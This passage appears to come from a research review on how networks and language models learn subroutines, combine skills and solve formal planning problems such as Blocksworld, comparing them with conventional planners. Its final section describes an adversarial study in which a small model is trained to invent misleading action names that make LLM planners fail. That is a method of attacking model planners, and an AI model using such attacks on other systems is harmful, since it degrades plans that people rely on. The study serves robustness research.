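In the second test the team took the labels away. They added another network, the metacontroller, which had to learn both a set of controllers and when to change from one to the next. At each step it proposes a new code, z̃, which is a short list of numbers, and a switch β between 0 and 1 determines how far the new code replaces the old one:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

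The metacontroller keeps the old code when β is near 0 and replaces it with the new code when β is near 1. Another part of the metacontroller turns the code into a table U, which acts on the frozen network as before. In the language of options, the controller supplies the policy and the switch supplies the stopping rule.

Using recordings of the same training courses, the metacontroller learned to improve the frozen network's predictions of the expert's actions. The part that proposes codes had access to the whole recording, including later events, because an observer often can't tell where an agent is heading until it arrives. On its own, this access would have allowed the codes to specify every action separately, so the training objective included a penalty on the amount of information in the codes. This penalty favors codes that predict many actions at once, such as "heading for blue."

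The switch became almost binary, and it flipped at nearly the same moments as the expert's true subgoal changed. Unlike Harb and colleagues, the team did not penalize switching itself, although the penalty on information tends to have a similar effect. Other recent work avoids the problem of when to stop. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026), for example, fixes the length of every large action in advance.

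The first network had to be frozen. When the team trained it together with the metacontroller, at most penalty strengths the metacontroller switched once at the beginning and never again. This is the collapse into one option that does everything. The network had formed divisions between subgoals while learning to predict actions, and further joint training destroyed the match between switches and subgoals.

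The timing was neat, but the individual codes were less reliable. In the robot world, the team took a code that had led to a certain colour and inserted it partway through a different attempt. The robot then reached that colour 36% of the time, up from 23%. For a transition that never appeared in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. However, these codes were sampled at random from other layouts, and a learner could look for better ones.

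### Reinforcement learning on the controllers

That search is the final stage, which Kobayashi and colleagues call internal RL. A new policy, which can't see the future, replaces the part of the metacontroller that proposed codes. The policy picks a code, the controller steers the frozen network until the switch flips, and then the policy picks again. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the entire test course and nothing for partial progress.

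Choosing among subgoals instead of single moves makes the search much smaller. There are 972 possible sequences of six subgoals drawn from a set of four, if the same one never comes twice in a row. If every controller worked perfectly, an agent that chose among them at random would therefore complete the grid course about once in a thousand attempts. The frozen network, choosing each action from its own predictions, would succeed about once in a million. Rewards are also easier to assign to the choices that earned them, because a successful run involves about six choices of subgoal instead of dozens of moves.

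Internal RL reached a high success rate in both worlds. Four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

- Ordinary fine-tuning, which applied reinforcement learning to the same pretrained network's individual actions. The network repeated patterns from its training data and hardly ever completed the new course, so it had almost no successes to learn from.
- CompILE, a method from 2019 that also learns to cut unlabelled recordings into segments. The team adapted it to their network and gave it a maximum number of segments and an expected switching rate, neither of which their own method received.
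- Internal RL with a metacontroller trained together with the first network, which stayed close to zero.
- Internal RL with a metacontroller that had to choose a new code at every step.

The last of these bears on Nachum and colleagues' explanation for earlier successes. The every-step version began with a fairly high success rate compared with the other versions that failed, so it was exploring usefully, but it failed to build on its successes. In this experiment, long actions therefore helped the agent learn from its experience as well as gather it. The two findings don't contradict each other, since the tasks and the learners were different.

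The difference from ordinary fine-tuning is large, but the test favours systems that learn subroutines, because its courses consist entirely of separable legs and the only reward comes at the end. The robot's success rates are also relative to the expert's. The expert completed only 70% of test courses, so a reported rate of 100% would mean that the robot finished 70% of its courses.

### What the learner still received from people

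People had already built the subgoals into the worlds. Every expert pursued one subgoal after another, so each recording contained the divisions that the metacontroller later found. Finding them without labels is impressive, but the metacontroller was recovering the structure of the experts' behaviour. It did not have to work out a useful way to split a problem that was still undivided.

The experts also had help. In the grid world, a program calculated the shortest routes. The robot expert used reinforcement learning, with an extra input showing which way to go and an extra reward for going that way. The final learner didn't get this extra reward, but it learned from an agent that did. The first network tolerated clumsy demonstrations, but the metacontroller was better at finding subgoals the closer the experts came to perfect play.

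In each world, the policy learned the order of the subgoals by trial and error, repeating a single test course until it found the sequence that produced the reward. It did not work out the order beforehand from a description of the task, and the experiment can't show whether it could. The experiment does show that a system can learn reusable parts without labels, then find a long new arrangement of them from one reward at the end. Option-critic and its successors had much the same aim, but Kobayashi and colleagues say that such methods tend to fail in practice. They also advise caution about their own result, and leave larger models and realistic tasks to future work.

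### Robots: people still name most of the parts

Household robots have to handle far messier worlds, and their developers have mostly divided the tasks into parts themselves. In SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, people defined a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table, and the system chose their order. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step towards the user's request. Other learned estimates gave the chance that each skill would succeed from the robot's current position. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product of the two estimates, then repeated the process.

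*Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026) still uses this design. A language model turns an instruction into a structured description of the task, and the system maps that description to operations in a shared skill library. The robot can gain new skills without retraining the old ones.

In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a robot model that writes the next subtask in words and then produces the movements to carry it out. This lets it name subtasks that are not on a fixed list. It learned to do so from recordings that people had divided into subtasks and labelled, but it chose the next subtask itself when the robot was working.

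Its successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), uses similar labels. People annotate segments of the recordings with detailed descriptions such as "open the fridge door". A second model, trained on the final frames of segments with especially good labels, generates pictures of what the scene should look like once the robot has made progress. When the robot is working, either a learned policy or a person can name the next subtask.

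Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 can combine its skills in new ways, for instance to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. A person first talks the robot through the job step by step. The team can then train the model on those instructions so that it generates them itself and the robot works without a coach. The robot's movements may combine old skills in a new way, but the person who coached it supplied the order of the steps.

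*RoboCoach* (2026) directly measures how well real robots carry out new combinations of learned skills. The experimenters left four long tasks out of training and then ran each one 20 times. The system combines several trained "experts", each responsible for part of the work. It succeeded in 65% of trials when it had to set a table and then make tea, but in 15% when it had to press a green button and pull a lamp cord. When it had to reverse a familiar order, it succeeded in 25% of trials in a task with shoes and a box, and in 35% in a task with two buttons. A single model that had learned all the skills together never succeeded. With 20 trials per task the percentages are rough, but 28 successes in 80 attempts against none is a clear difference. The experimenters chose the order of the steps, so these figures measure whether the robot could carry out a new order, not whether it could devise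 one.

A robot can fail at a sequence of steps even when it can do each one. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) trained robots on 16 single-step tasks and tested them on 13 tasks with several stages. It distinguished mistakes in choosing the next subtask, timing the switch to it, and carrying it out. The main problem was the state of the scene when one skill ended and the next began. In training, every skill had started from a standard position, but in a sequence it had to start from wherever the previous skill had left the arm and the objects. The skills worked only from a limited set of starting states, and option-critic had left out the part of an option that specifies this set.

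## Proofs and laboratory tests of recombining learned skills

A robot may fail at a new sequence of familiar skills because it started one of them with its arm in the wrong place. To study recombination without such physical errors, researchers often work with words, symbols and numbers. They can also control which parts a network has practised, and in which combinations, far more tightly than they could for a model trained on much of the web.

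### SCAN: knowing "jump" but not "jump twice"

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack an ability people take for granted. Anyone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a test of this called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command has one correct translation into a sequence of actions. For example:

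jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, "thrice" means doing something three times, and "and" joins two parts in order. A learner that has learned these rules can translate any command, even one it has never seen.

Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks, which were then the usual design for machine translation, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. When they held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of them right. Training on only about 4% of the commands was enough for 93% accuracy. But the held-out commands closely resembled ones in the training set.

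The networks did much worse when the held-out commands differed systematically from the training commands. After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network correctly translated 20.8% of the longer ones, or 60.2% when the researchers gave it the number of actions to produce. In another test, the networks trained on "jump" only by itself but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The best of them correctly translated 1.2% of the combinations containing "jump".

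The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3%. The difference seems to come from how often the network produces each action in training. Even if it never sees "turn left" in a combination, it often produces the action LTURN because commands such as "walk left" require it, but it produces JUMP only when the whole command is "jump". Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. So the networks could recombine a command after seeing it in enough combinations, whereas a person who knows what "twice" means needs no examples of jumping twice.

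SCAN is an imperfect measure of the ability to recombine learned skills. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply that Baroni himself co-wrote, argues that a network can do well on SCAN without generalising strongly. SCAN also doesn't test planning, because every command spells out the order of its parts.

### Teaching a network to recombine

In their first paper, Lake and Baroni suggested giving a network many small learning problems governed by similar rules, so that it would have to discover what the rules had in common. They tried this six years later in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023, *Nature*), training a standard network on a long series of episodes. Each episode introduced made-up words with new meanings, gave a few examples of how to use them, and then posed a new instruction. A word that stood for a red circle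 in one episode might stand for something else in the next, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to work them out from the examples and combine them.

People took the same kind of test. James Devitt reports in New York University's press release that the network did as well as the human participants and sometimes better, and that both outperformed ChatGPT and GPT-4. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as assuming that each word stands for exactly one symbol.

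The training episodes taught the network to recombine, which Lake and Baroni acknowledge by making their claim about networks "optimized for their compositional skills". The result still counters Fodor and Pylyshyn's doubt that such a network could have the ability at all. People also get years of practice at combining words, so practice alone doesn't make the comparison with them unfair. But these episodes were a strong form of curriculum, because somebody designed them so that the network could succeed only by recombining.

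The network's failures suggest that it learned the particular kinds of recombination it was trained on. It handled new combinations of words in SCAN almost perfectly, but it failed when the correct output was longer than any in its training.

### Why one layer can't always compose two functions

Lake and Baroni's experiments test what networks learn, while other research examines the limits of what networks could compute even with ideal training. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou prove one such limit for the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text collect information from other positions.

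Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of *n* people and the birthplace of each of *n* mothers, followed by the question "Where was Ann's mother born?" If g gives a person's mother and f gives a woman's birthplace, the answer is f(g(Ann)). The proof represents this with three people. Grace knows g, Faye knows f, and Xavier knows only the name "Ann". Grace and Faye may each send Xavier one message, without hearing from anyone first.

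Grace can help Xavier identify Ann's mother. Faye doesn't know which woman matters, so she has to describe the birthplaces of all of them. With *n* possible birthplaces for each of *n* women, there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists lead to the same message. Those lists give different birthplaces for at least one woman. If she is Ann's mother, Xavier gives the same answer for both lists and is wrong about one of them.

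In a transformer with one layer, the position that produces the answer is in Xavier's situation. The layer has H attention "heads", and each brings back an average made of *d* numbers, plus one number for the total weight, all stored with *p* bits. The layer must therefore make mistakes on some inputs whenever

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

A layer with 8 heads, 64 numbers per average and 16 bits per number can carry 8,320 bits. A list of 1,000 birthplaces needs about 9,966 bits, so this layer can't answer every such question correctly. The proof doesn't establish how often the layer will be wrong.

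The limit is much looser for large models. With 32 heads and 4,096 numbers, the same formula gives about 2.1 million bits, enough for about 124,000 birthplaces. Real models also have dozens of layers, and each acts as another round of messages. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to multiple layers and shows that a model with L layers has the same kind of limit on a chain of L functions, unless it is large enough for the input. Adding layers allows longer chains, but a model with any fixed number of layers still can't handle some chains.

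Once the model has written the name of Ann's mother as an intermediate step, that name is part of the text, and attention can go straight to her entry in the list. In the story, Faye now knows which woman Xavier means and only has to send one birthplace, which takes 10 bits instead of 9,966. The model has replaced one composition with two lookups, and it can repeat this for as long as it keeps writing. It still has to choose a useful intermediate step, which the proof doesn't address.

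### Two-step questions with immediate answers

Researchers test how well models can combine facts without writing out the steps by asking two-step factual questions and requiring an immediate answer. An example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

A model may answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can answer without working out the year. The researchers therefore removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data.

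*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out such shortcuts by using invented facts. The researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts and then asked questions that required combining two of them. The models failed when they had to answer at once but did well when they could write out their reasoning. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one without doing so, so how a model learned a fact seems to affect whether it can use that fact as a step.

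Newer models do better with real facts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote questions designed to make memorised answers and lucky guesses unlikely. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step questions the figures were 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and no model did much better than chance on four-step questions. The Gemini figures are less certain because its developers provide no way to turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt rejected any response that included reasoning, but he might have missed some hidden reasoning.

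The two newer models scored somewhat higher when filler text followed the question. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 and still required an immediate answer, which raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. The numbers contain no information about the question, but they give the network more positions in which to compute.

Small models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a birth year. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, stayed near that level, except for the largest transformers, which reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed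 most of that advantage.

The function-composition proof can't explain this failure. A list of three birth years, each drawn from three possibilities, has only 27 versions, so specifying one takes fewer than five bits. These models could hold that much information but hadn't learned the procedure. A much larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, did two and three lookups perfectly in Greenblatt's version of the task, where the prompt contained complete tables of facts and repeated them. Researchers have also found internal circuits that carry out both steps of some two-step questions.

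These tests measure a fairly narrow ability, since agents working on long tasks can usually write at any length. But the results suggest that the models Greenblatt tested could not have worked out a plan of dozens of dependent steps before writing their first word.

### Multiplication and familiar fragments

Writing out the steps helps only if the model carries them out correctly. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied a type of logic puzzle, a dynamic-programming problem and long multiplication. They drew each solution as a computation graph, in which each node is an intermediate result and arrows connect it to the results that depend on it. The school method of multiplication takes nine single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 25 for two five-digit numbers, plus the carrying and adding.

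Accuracy fell steeply as the graphs grew. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and almost none of the larger ones. After fine-tuning on a huge number of solved examples, GPT-3, an earlier model, was nearly perfect on sizes in its training data but failed on bigger numbers, even when the training examples showed every step.

Dziri and colleagues attribute this to the models matching fragments of solutions they had seen. When a model solved a problem correctly, its training data tended to contain more pieces of that problem's graph. Even when models got a product wrong, they often got some of its digits right. In 47 × 36 = 1,692, for example, the final 2 depends only on 7 × 6, so a model can learn it as a pattern without doing the whole multiplication.

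The evidence for matching is a correlation, which has other possible explanations. For example, a student who follows the proper method will also make fewer mistakes on familiar pieces. The failure on larger numbers is better evidence that the models hadn't learned a general method, but errors accumulate over many steps, so a model can have learned a method and still get a long calculation wrong. The models were also from 2023, before developers routinely used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length.

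### Training on pairs and testing on longer chains

Developers now commonly let a language model attempt problems and reward it for correct final answers. Some researchers believe this teaches the model new skills, while others think it only makes the model favour answers it could already produce. The question is hard to settle with ordinary mathematics problems, because nobody knows exactly what a model has already learned from the web.

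Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided that problem by making up their own skills. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One of them, func_16, removes adjacent duplicate letters. Others on their list add a reversed copy of the string to its end, or delete its vowels. Applying these three to "tiheass" gives:

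1. Remove adjacent duplicates: tiheas
2. Add the reversed copy: tiheassaehit
3. Delete the vowels: thssht

The order matters, because if the model adds the reversed copy before removing the duplicates, it gets "thsht", which has one *s* instead of two.

The team first taught Llama 3.1 8B the individual functions. They showed it the definitions, collected its correct answers, and then fine-tuned it on those answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each name meant. Next they split the functions into two groups. The model practised on one group, and the test used only combinations from the other. It never saw a definition again. This table shows the approximate accuracy after different kinds of practice:

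| Practice in the second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | under 3% |

Practice on pairs therefore carried over to new functions and longer chains. A version of the training that mixed pairs with single functions gave similar results. Accuracy on chains of four rose from 1% to about 15%.

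Yuan and colleagues used another model to sort the errors on three-function problems. Before training on pairs of functions, the model ignored the combination in more than half its answers, for instance by analysing only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it never did so, and most of its remaining mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly. Accuracy still fell faster than a constant error rate per function would predict. If 64% accuracy on pairs means 80% for each function, accuracy on chains of three should be about 51%. The growing length of the strings may explain some of the gap.

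They also tested whether the earlier model already had the skill but used it too rarely. If so, giving that model more attempts should let it catch up. Instead, on chains of five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. This is good evidence that training added something the earlier model could hardly ever produce.

The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. One that had also practised combining string functions solved 35%, although it had never practised Countdown with reinforcement learning. A model that had practised the string functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

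### Does practice have to include combinations?

Several later experiments support Yuan and colleagues' view that practising parts separately is a poor way to learn to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used operations on data structures. A single task might be to insert a number into a list. A combined task might start with [1, 2, 3] and require the model to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and then insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

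Practice on single operations hardly improved performance on mixed sequences, while practice on sequences improved or preserved performance on single operations. On the hardest task, which required building separate branches and merging them, models trained on single steps performed those steps almost perfectly but still fell to near zero on large combined problems. This suggests that the difference did not arise simply because a sequence contains more practice per example. He and colleagues attribute the failure to small errors that compound and to the fact that each step in a sequence starts from a state produced by the previous step, which may look unlike anything in single-step practice. Robots that had learned each skill from a standard starting position had the same difficulty.

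Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning alone can get a model to start combining learned skills. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on arithmetic with relabelled numbers. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on chains of three to five problems, where each answer fed into the next. The model improved greatly if the fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not at all if it had included only separate problems. They describe this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

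Two differences between the studies might explain this. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to longer chains, and a model has almost nothing to learn from when it almost never succeeds. Their model was also less than a fifth the size of the one Yuan and colleagues used.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, suggest a position between the two. They trained a transformer from scratch on chains of symbol replacements, so they knew all of its training data. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. This first made the basic replacements more reliable and then produced valid shortcuts that did several replacements in one step, a simple form of temporal abstraction. Whether the shortcuts appeared depended on how the earlier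 training had organised the basic steps. The main result also held for a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, when it simplified logic circuits.

### When the problem doesn't give the order

Tests that use nested functions or lists of operations give the model the order of steps, as the experimenters did for the robots, so they don't test whether the model can work out the order itself.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, came closer to testing that. They used 40 templates to generate mathematics problems and separated three ways in which a test can go beyond training:

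- **Harder versions.** A model trained to count rectangles in an octagon has to count them in a dodecagon.
- **New combinations.** A model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, finding the roots of polynomials. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.
- **New strategies.** A model learns to count words by listing cases. The test has too many cases, so it is better to count everything and subtract what isn't allowed.

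In the polynomial problem, the first expression factors into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second into (x² + 1)(x² − 4), which gives x² + 1 as the answer. The question doesn't mention factoring, so the solver has to see that factoring the polynomials first lets them apply the idea of a common divisor. An example of the third kind is counting the words of length n that can be made from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. With unlimited copies there would be 3ⁿ words, but the three words that repeat one letter throughout would need n copies of it, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

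In OMEGA, reinforcement learning on Qwen models clearly helped with harder versions of problems, gave limited gains on new combinations, and did little or nothing for new strategies. Yuan and colleagues reply that the training never rewarded the models for combining skills. That may be right, but OMEGA also set a harder task. Its designers wanted problems that required models to merge skills, not just apply one after another. The studies are therefore compatible. Models can learn to run familiar steps in a new order that somebody gives them, but working out which steps belong together is harder.

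Countdown also leaves that choice to the model. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each solution as a tree showing which numbers the model combined first. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and used tree shapes that were new to them. This is better evidence that models can organise a solution than their success on nested functions. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on trees that lean to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), possibly because a model writing from left to right has to choose the subtraction before it has worked out the number to subtract.

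### What the artificial tasks leave out

With invented functions, researchers can say that a model had never seen a combination, and they can change one part of its training at a time. They can seldom do either with natural problems. But the invented tasks are unusually tidy, with clear boundaries between skills, a fixed effect for each skill, and answers that a program can check immediately. Few real projects are divided so clearly, and an early mistake may stay hidden for a long time. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their functions may not capture reasoning in which the skills are less distinct.

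Some evidence suggests that the results extend beyond string functions. In tasks where models call software tools, He and colleagues found early signs of the same pattern. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems with checkable answers so that a model needs the answer to one before it can solve the next. Training on joined pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These problems are more natural than string functions, but the researchers still chose the parts and joined them in order.

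## Formal planning problems and puzzles

In most experiments on recombining skills, the researchers fixed the order of the steps. A formal planning problem specifies the possible actions but not their order. For more than fifty years, computer scientists have written programs that solve such problems, so language models can be compared with strong existing programs.

### Three blocks on a table

A planning problem consists of a start state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is the list of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the list or deletes from it. An agent can take action *a* in state *s* if *s* contains all of *a*'s preconditions, and the next state is

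s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) and add(a) are the facts that *a* deletes and adds. A plan is valid if the preconditions of each action hold when its turn comes and the final state meets the goal.

The most common teaching example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack it. It can hold only one block at a time and can't lift a block with another on top. In one problem, C starts on A, B starts by itself, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

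It is tempting to finish one half of the goal and then do the other. But if the hand first puts A on B, it has to take A off again to lift B. If it first puts B on C, then A is at the bottom of the pile. The solution is to start on one half, complete the other, and then come back:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Textbooks call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who studied it in the 1970s. It is a very small example of why dividing a goal into parts isn't enough.

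A computer can check this plan by applying the formula six times, which takes almost no time and requires no subjective judgement. Finding a plan can take far longer, because the number of states grows quickly with the number of blocks. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements and ten blocks in nearly 59 million. Putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up always works in Blocksworld, but finding the shortest plan is much harder.

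People have already done the abstraction in these problems, as with AlphaZero's list of legal moves, because the solver receives "stack B on C" as a single step. The solver may still group actions into larger units, such as "clear the table", but these problems mainly test whether it can put given actions in a workable order.

### PlanBench and the case against language models

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argued for years that language models could not plan. Models often wrote sensible plans for everyday tasks, but they might have been retrieving these from their training data. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) investigated this with a large set of automatically checked planning tests. The best-known part contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks that take 2 to 16 steps to solve. The prompt explained the rules in English and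 gave one solved example.

GPT-4 solved 34.3% of these problems. When given a sequence of actions, it correctly predicted the resulting state only 31.8% of the time. Since planning requires keeping track of the blocks, this may explain some of its failures.

The group then disguised the problems by changing the names and keeping the logic. In a sample prompt from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the actions are called "Attack", "Feast", "Succumb" and "Overcome". "Attack" stands for picking up a block. It requires "Province" (the block is clear), "Planet" (the block is on the table) and "Harmony" (the hand is empty), and it results in "Pain" (the hand is holding the block). A conventional planning program treats the two versions as the same problem, but GPT-4's score fell to 4.3%. It reached only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the terms back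 into blocks.

Results improved in 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that it solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. But it solved only 23.6% of larger, undisguised problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. When the goal was impossible, it correctly identified the problem as unsolvable in 27% of cases and produced a complete but necessarily wrong plan in 54%. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in an average of 0.265 seconds each on a personal computer, while o1-preview took about 40 seconds and cost 42 cents per problem.

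### Newer models against the best planning programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and the 2026 version of their study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains (types of problem) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks and need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

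Each model received the problem in the formal language that planning programs use. The prompt also contained solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, but no strategy for solving the problem. The models had one attempt at each problem and could not run code or use other tools. A separate program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per problem.

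Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. Scorpion Maidu, a planner that had won one of the competition's tracks, solved 234, and two other strong planners solved 227 and 204. GPT-5 solved 205. The older GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

The team then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, a fall of about 6%. GPT-5 fell by about 26%, from 205 to 152, and GPT-4.1 dropped to zero. The conventional planners' scores didn't change, because names make no difference to them. This table gives the number of problems solved out of 45 in each domain:

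| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with several vehicles | 31 | 16 | 15 |
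| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 33 | 30 | 34 |

The model's overall lead comes entirely from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. Without them, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 181 to 156. The model was weakest in Rovers, where it solved about half as many problems as the planner. It also trailed in Sokoban, a game in which one bad push can make the goal unreachable. Researchers have used Sokoban to look for planning inside neural networks. The model's nine failures in Miconic are more surprising, because moving a lift up and down requires little foresight. These problems have up to 470 passengers, so the model may have had the right method but made a mistake in a very long plan.

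An 11-problem lead is also small for a test with one attempt per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with random names than with meaningful ones, and Gemini 3 Pro also solved four more in Blocksworld. Random names are unlikely to help, so differences of this size are probably noise. The results suggest that the best model did about as well as the best planners on this set, which is still a complete reversal of the results from 2022.

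### Did the models recognise the problems?

Random strings hide the names in a problem but not its structure. Gemini's chain of thought shows that it often recognized the domain anyway, for example by inferring that a grid with movable objects must be Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues report that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains.

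The model solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it didn't identify, going from 141 to 134, and seven fewer in the four it did, going from 104 to 97. If success had depended on recognising a familiar problem, the model should have done much worse in the domains it didn't identify. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain its high score, although a model can use something it has learned without naming it in its chain of thought.

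All eight domains come from a public competition, and some are decades old, so the model's training data probably included good strategies for them. In Blocksworld, the model often used the standard method of putting every block on the table first. This divides the task into two stages, but the model may not have invented the method. It still had to apply it to hundreds of blocks in an unpublished arrangement, and some of the plans ran to more than 200 steps. Nobody supplied the order of those steps, and the prompt included no search procedure. This result is some of the clearest evidence that a language model can sequence given actions by itself.

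DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory, while the conventional planners run on a single processor core and usually need seconds for the problems they solve. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy use at several orders of magnitude. Conventional planners also produce only valid plans, whereas somebody has to check a model's answer.

One way to reduce the cost is to have a model write a planning program once and then run the program. In *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o writes Python programs for a domain, the system tests them on sample problems, and the model revises the ones that produce the shortest plans. This process cost an average of $1.82 per domain, and the finished program solved new problems in about half a second. On a scale where shorter plans score higher, the programs averaged 0.91 and the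 best conventional planners 0.93. The model finds a general method, but it does so through a cycle of testing and revision that people designed.

### Names chosen to mislead

Unlike random strings, which carry no meaning, wrong names can mislead a model. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail, rewarding it whenever a target model produced a wrong plan for the renamed problem. They used a conventional solver to confirm that every renamed problem still had a solution.

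The problems were easy; in one, an agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. DeepSeek-R1 solved 83% of these with the original names, 73% with random English words and 14% with names from the trained model. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 93% to 16%, although the names had been optimised against a different model. In Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89% to 33%. It recovered to 76% when a checking program identified its errors and let it try again.

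Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each misleading name really meant. It usually could, even for the names that had caused the most failures, and it planned well once the problem used its translations. So the model could understand the rules and plan, but had difficulty doing both at once. GPT-4 had a different weakness, since a ready-made translation hardly helped it.

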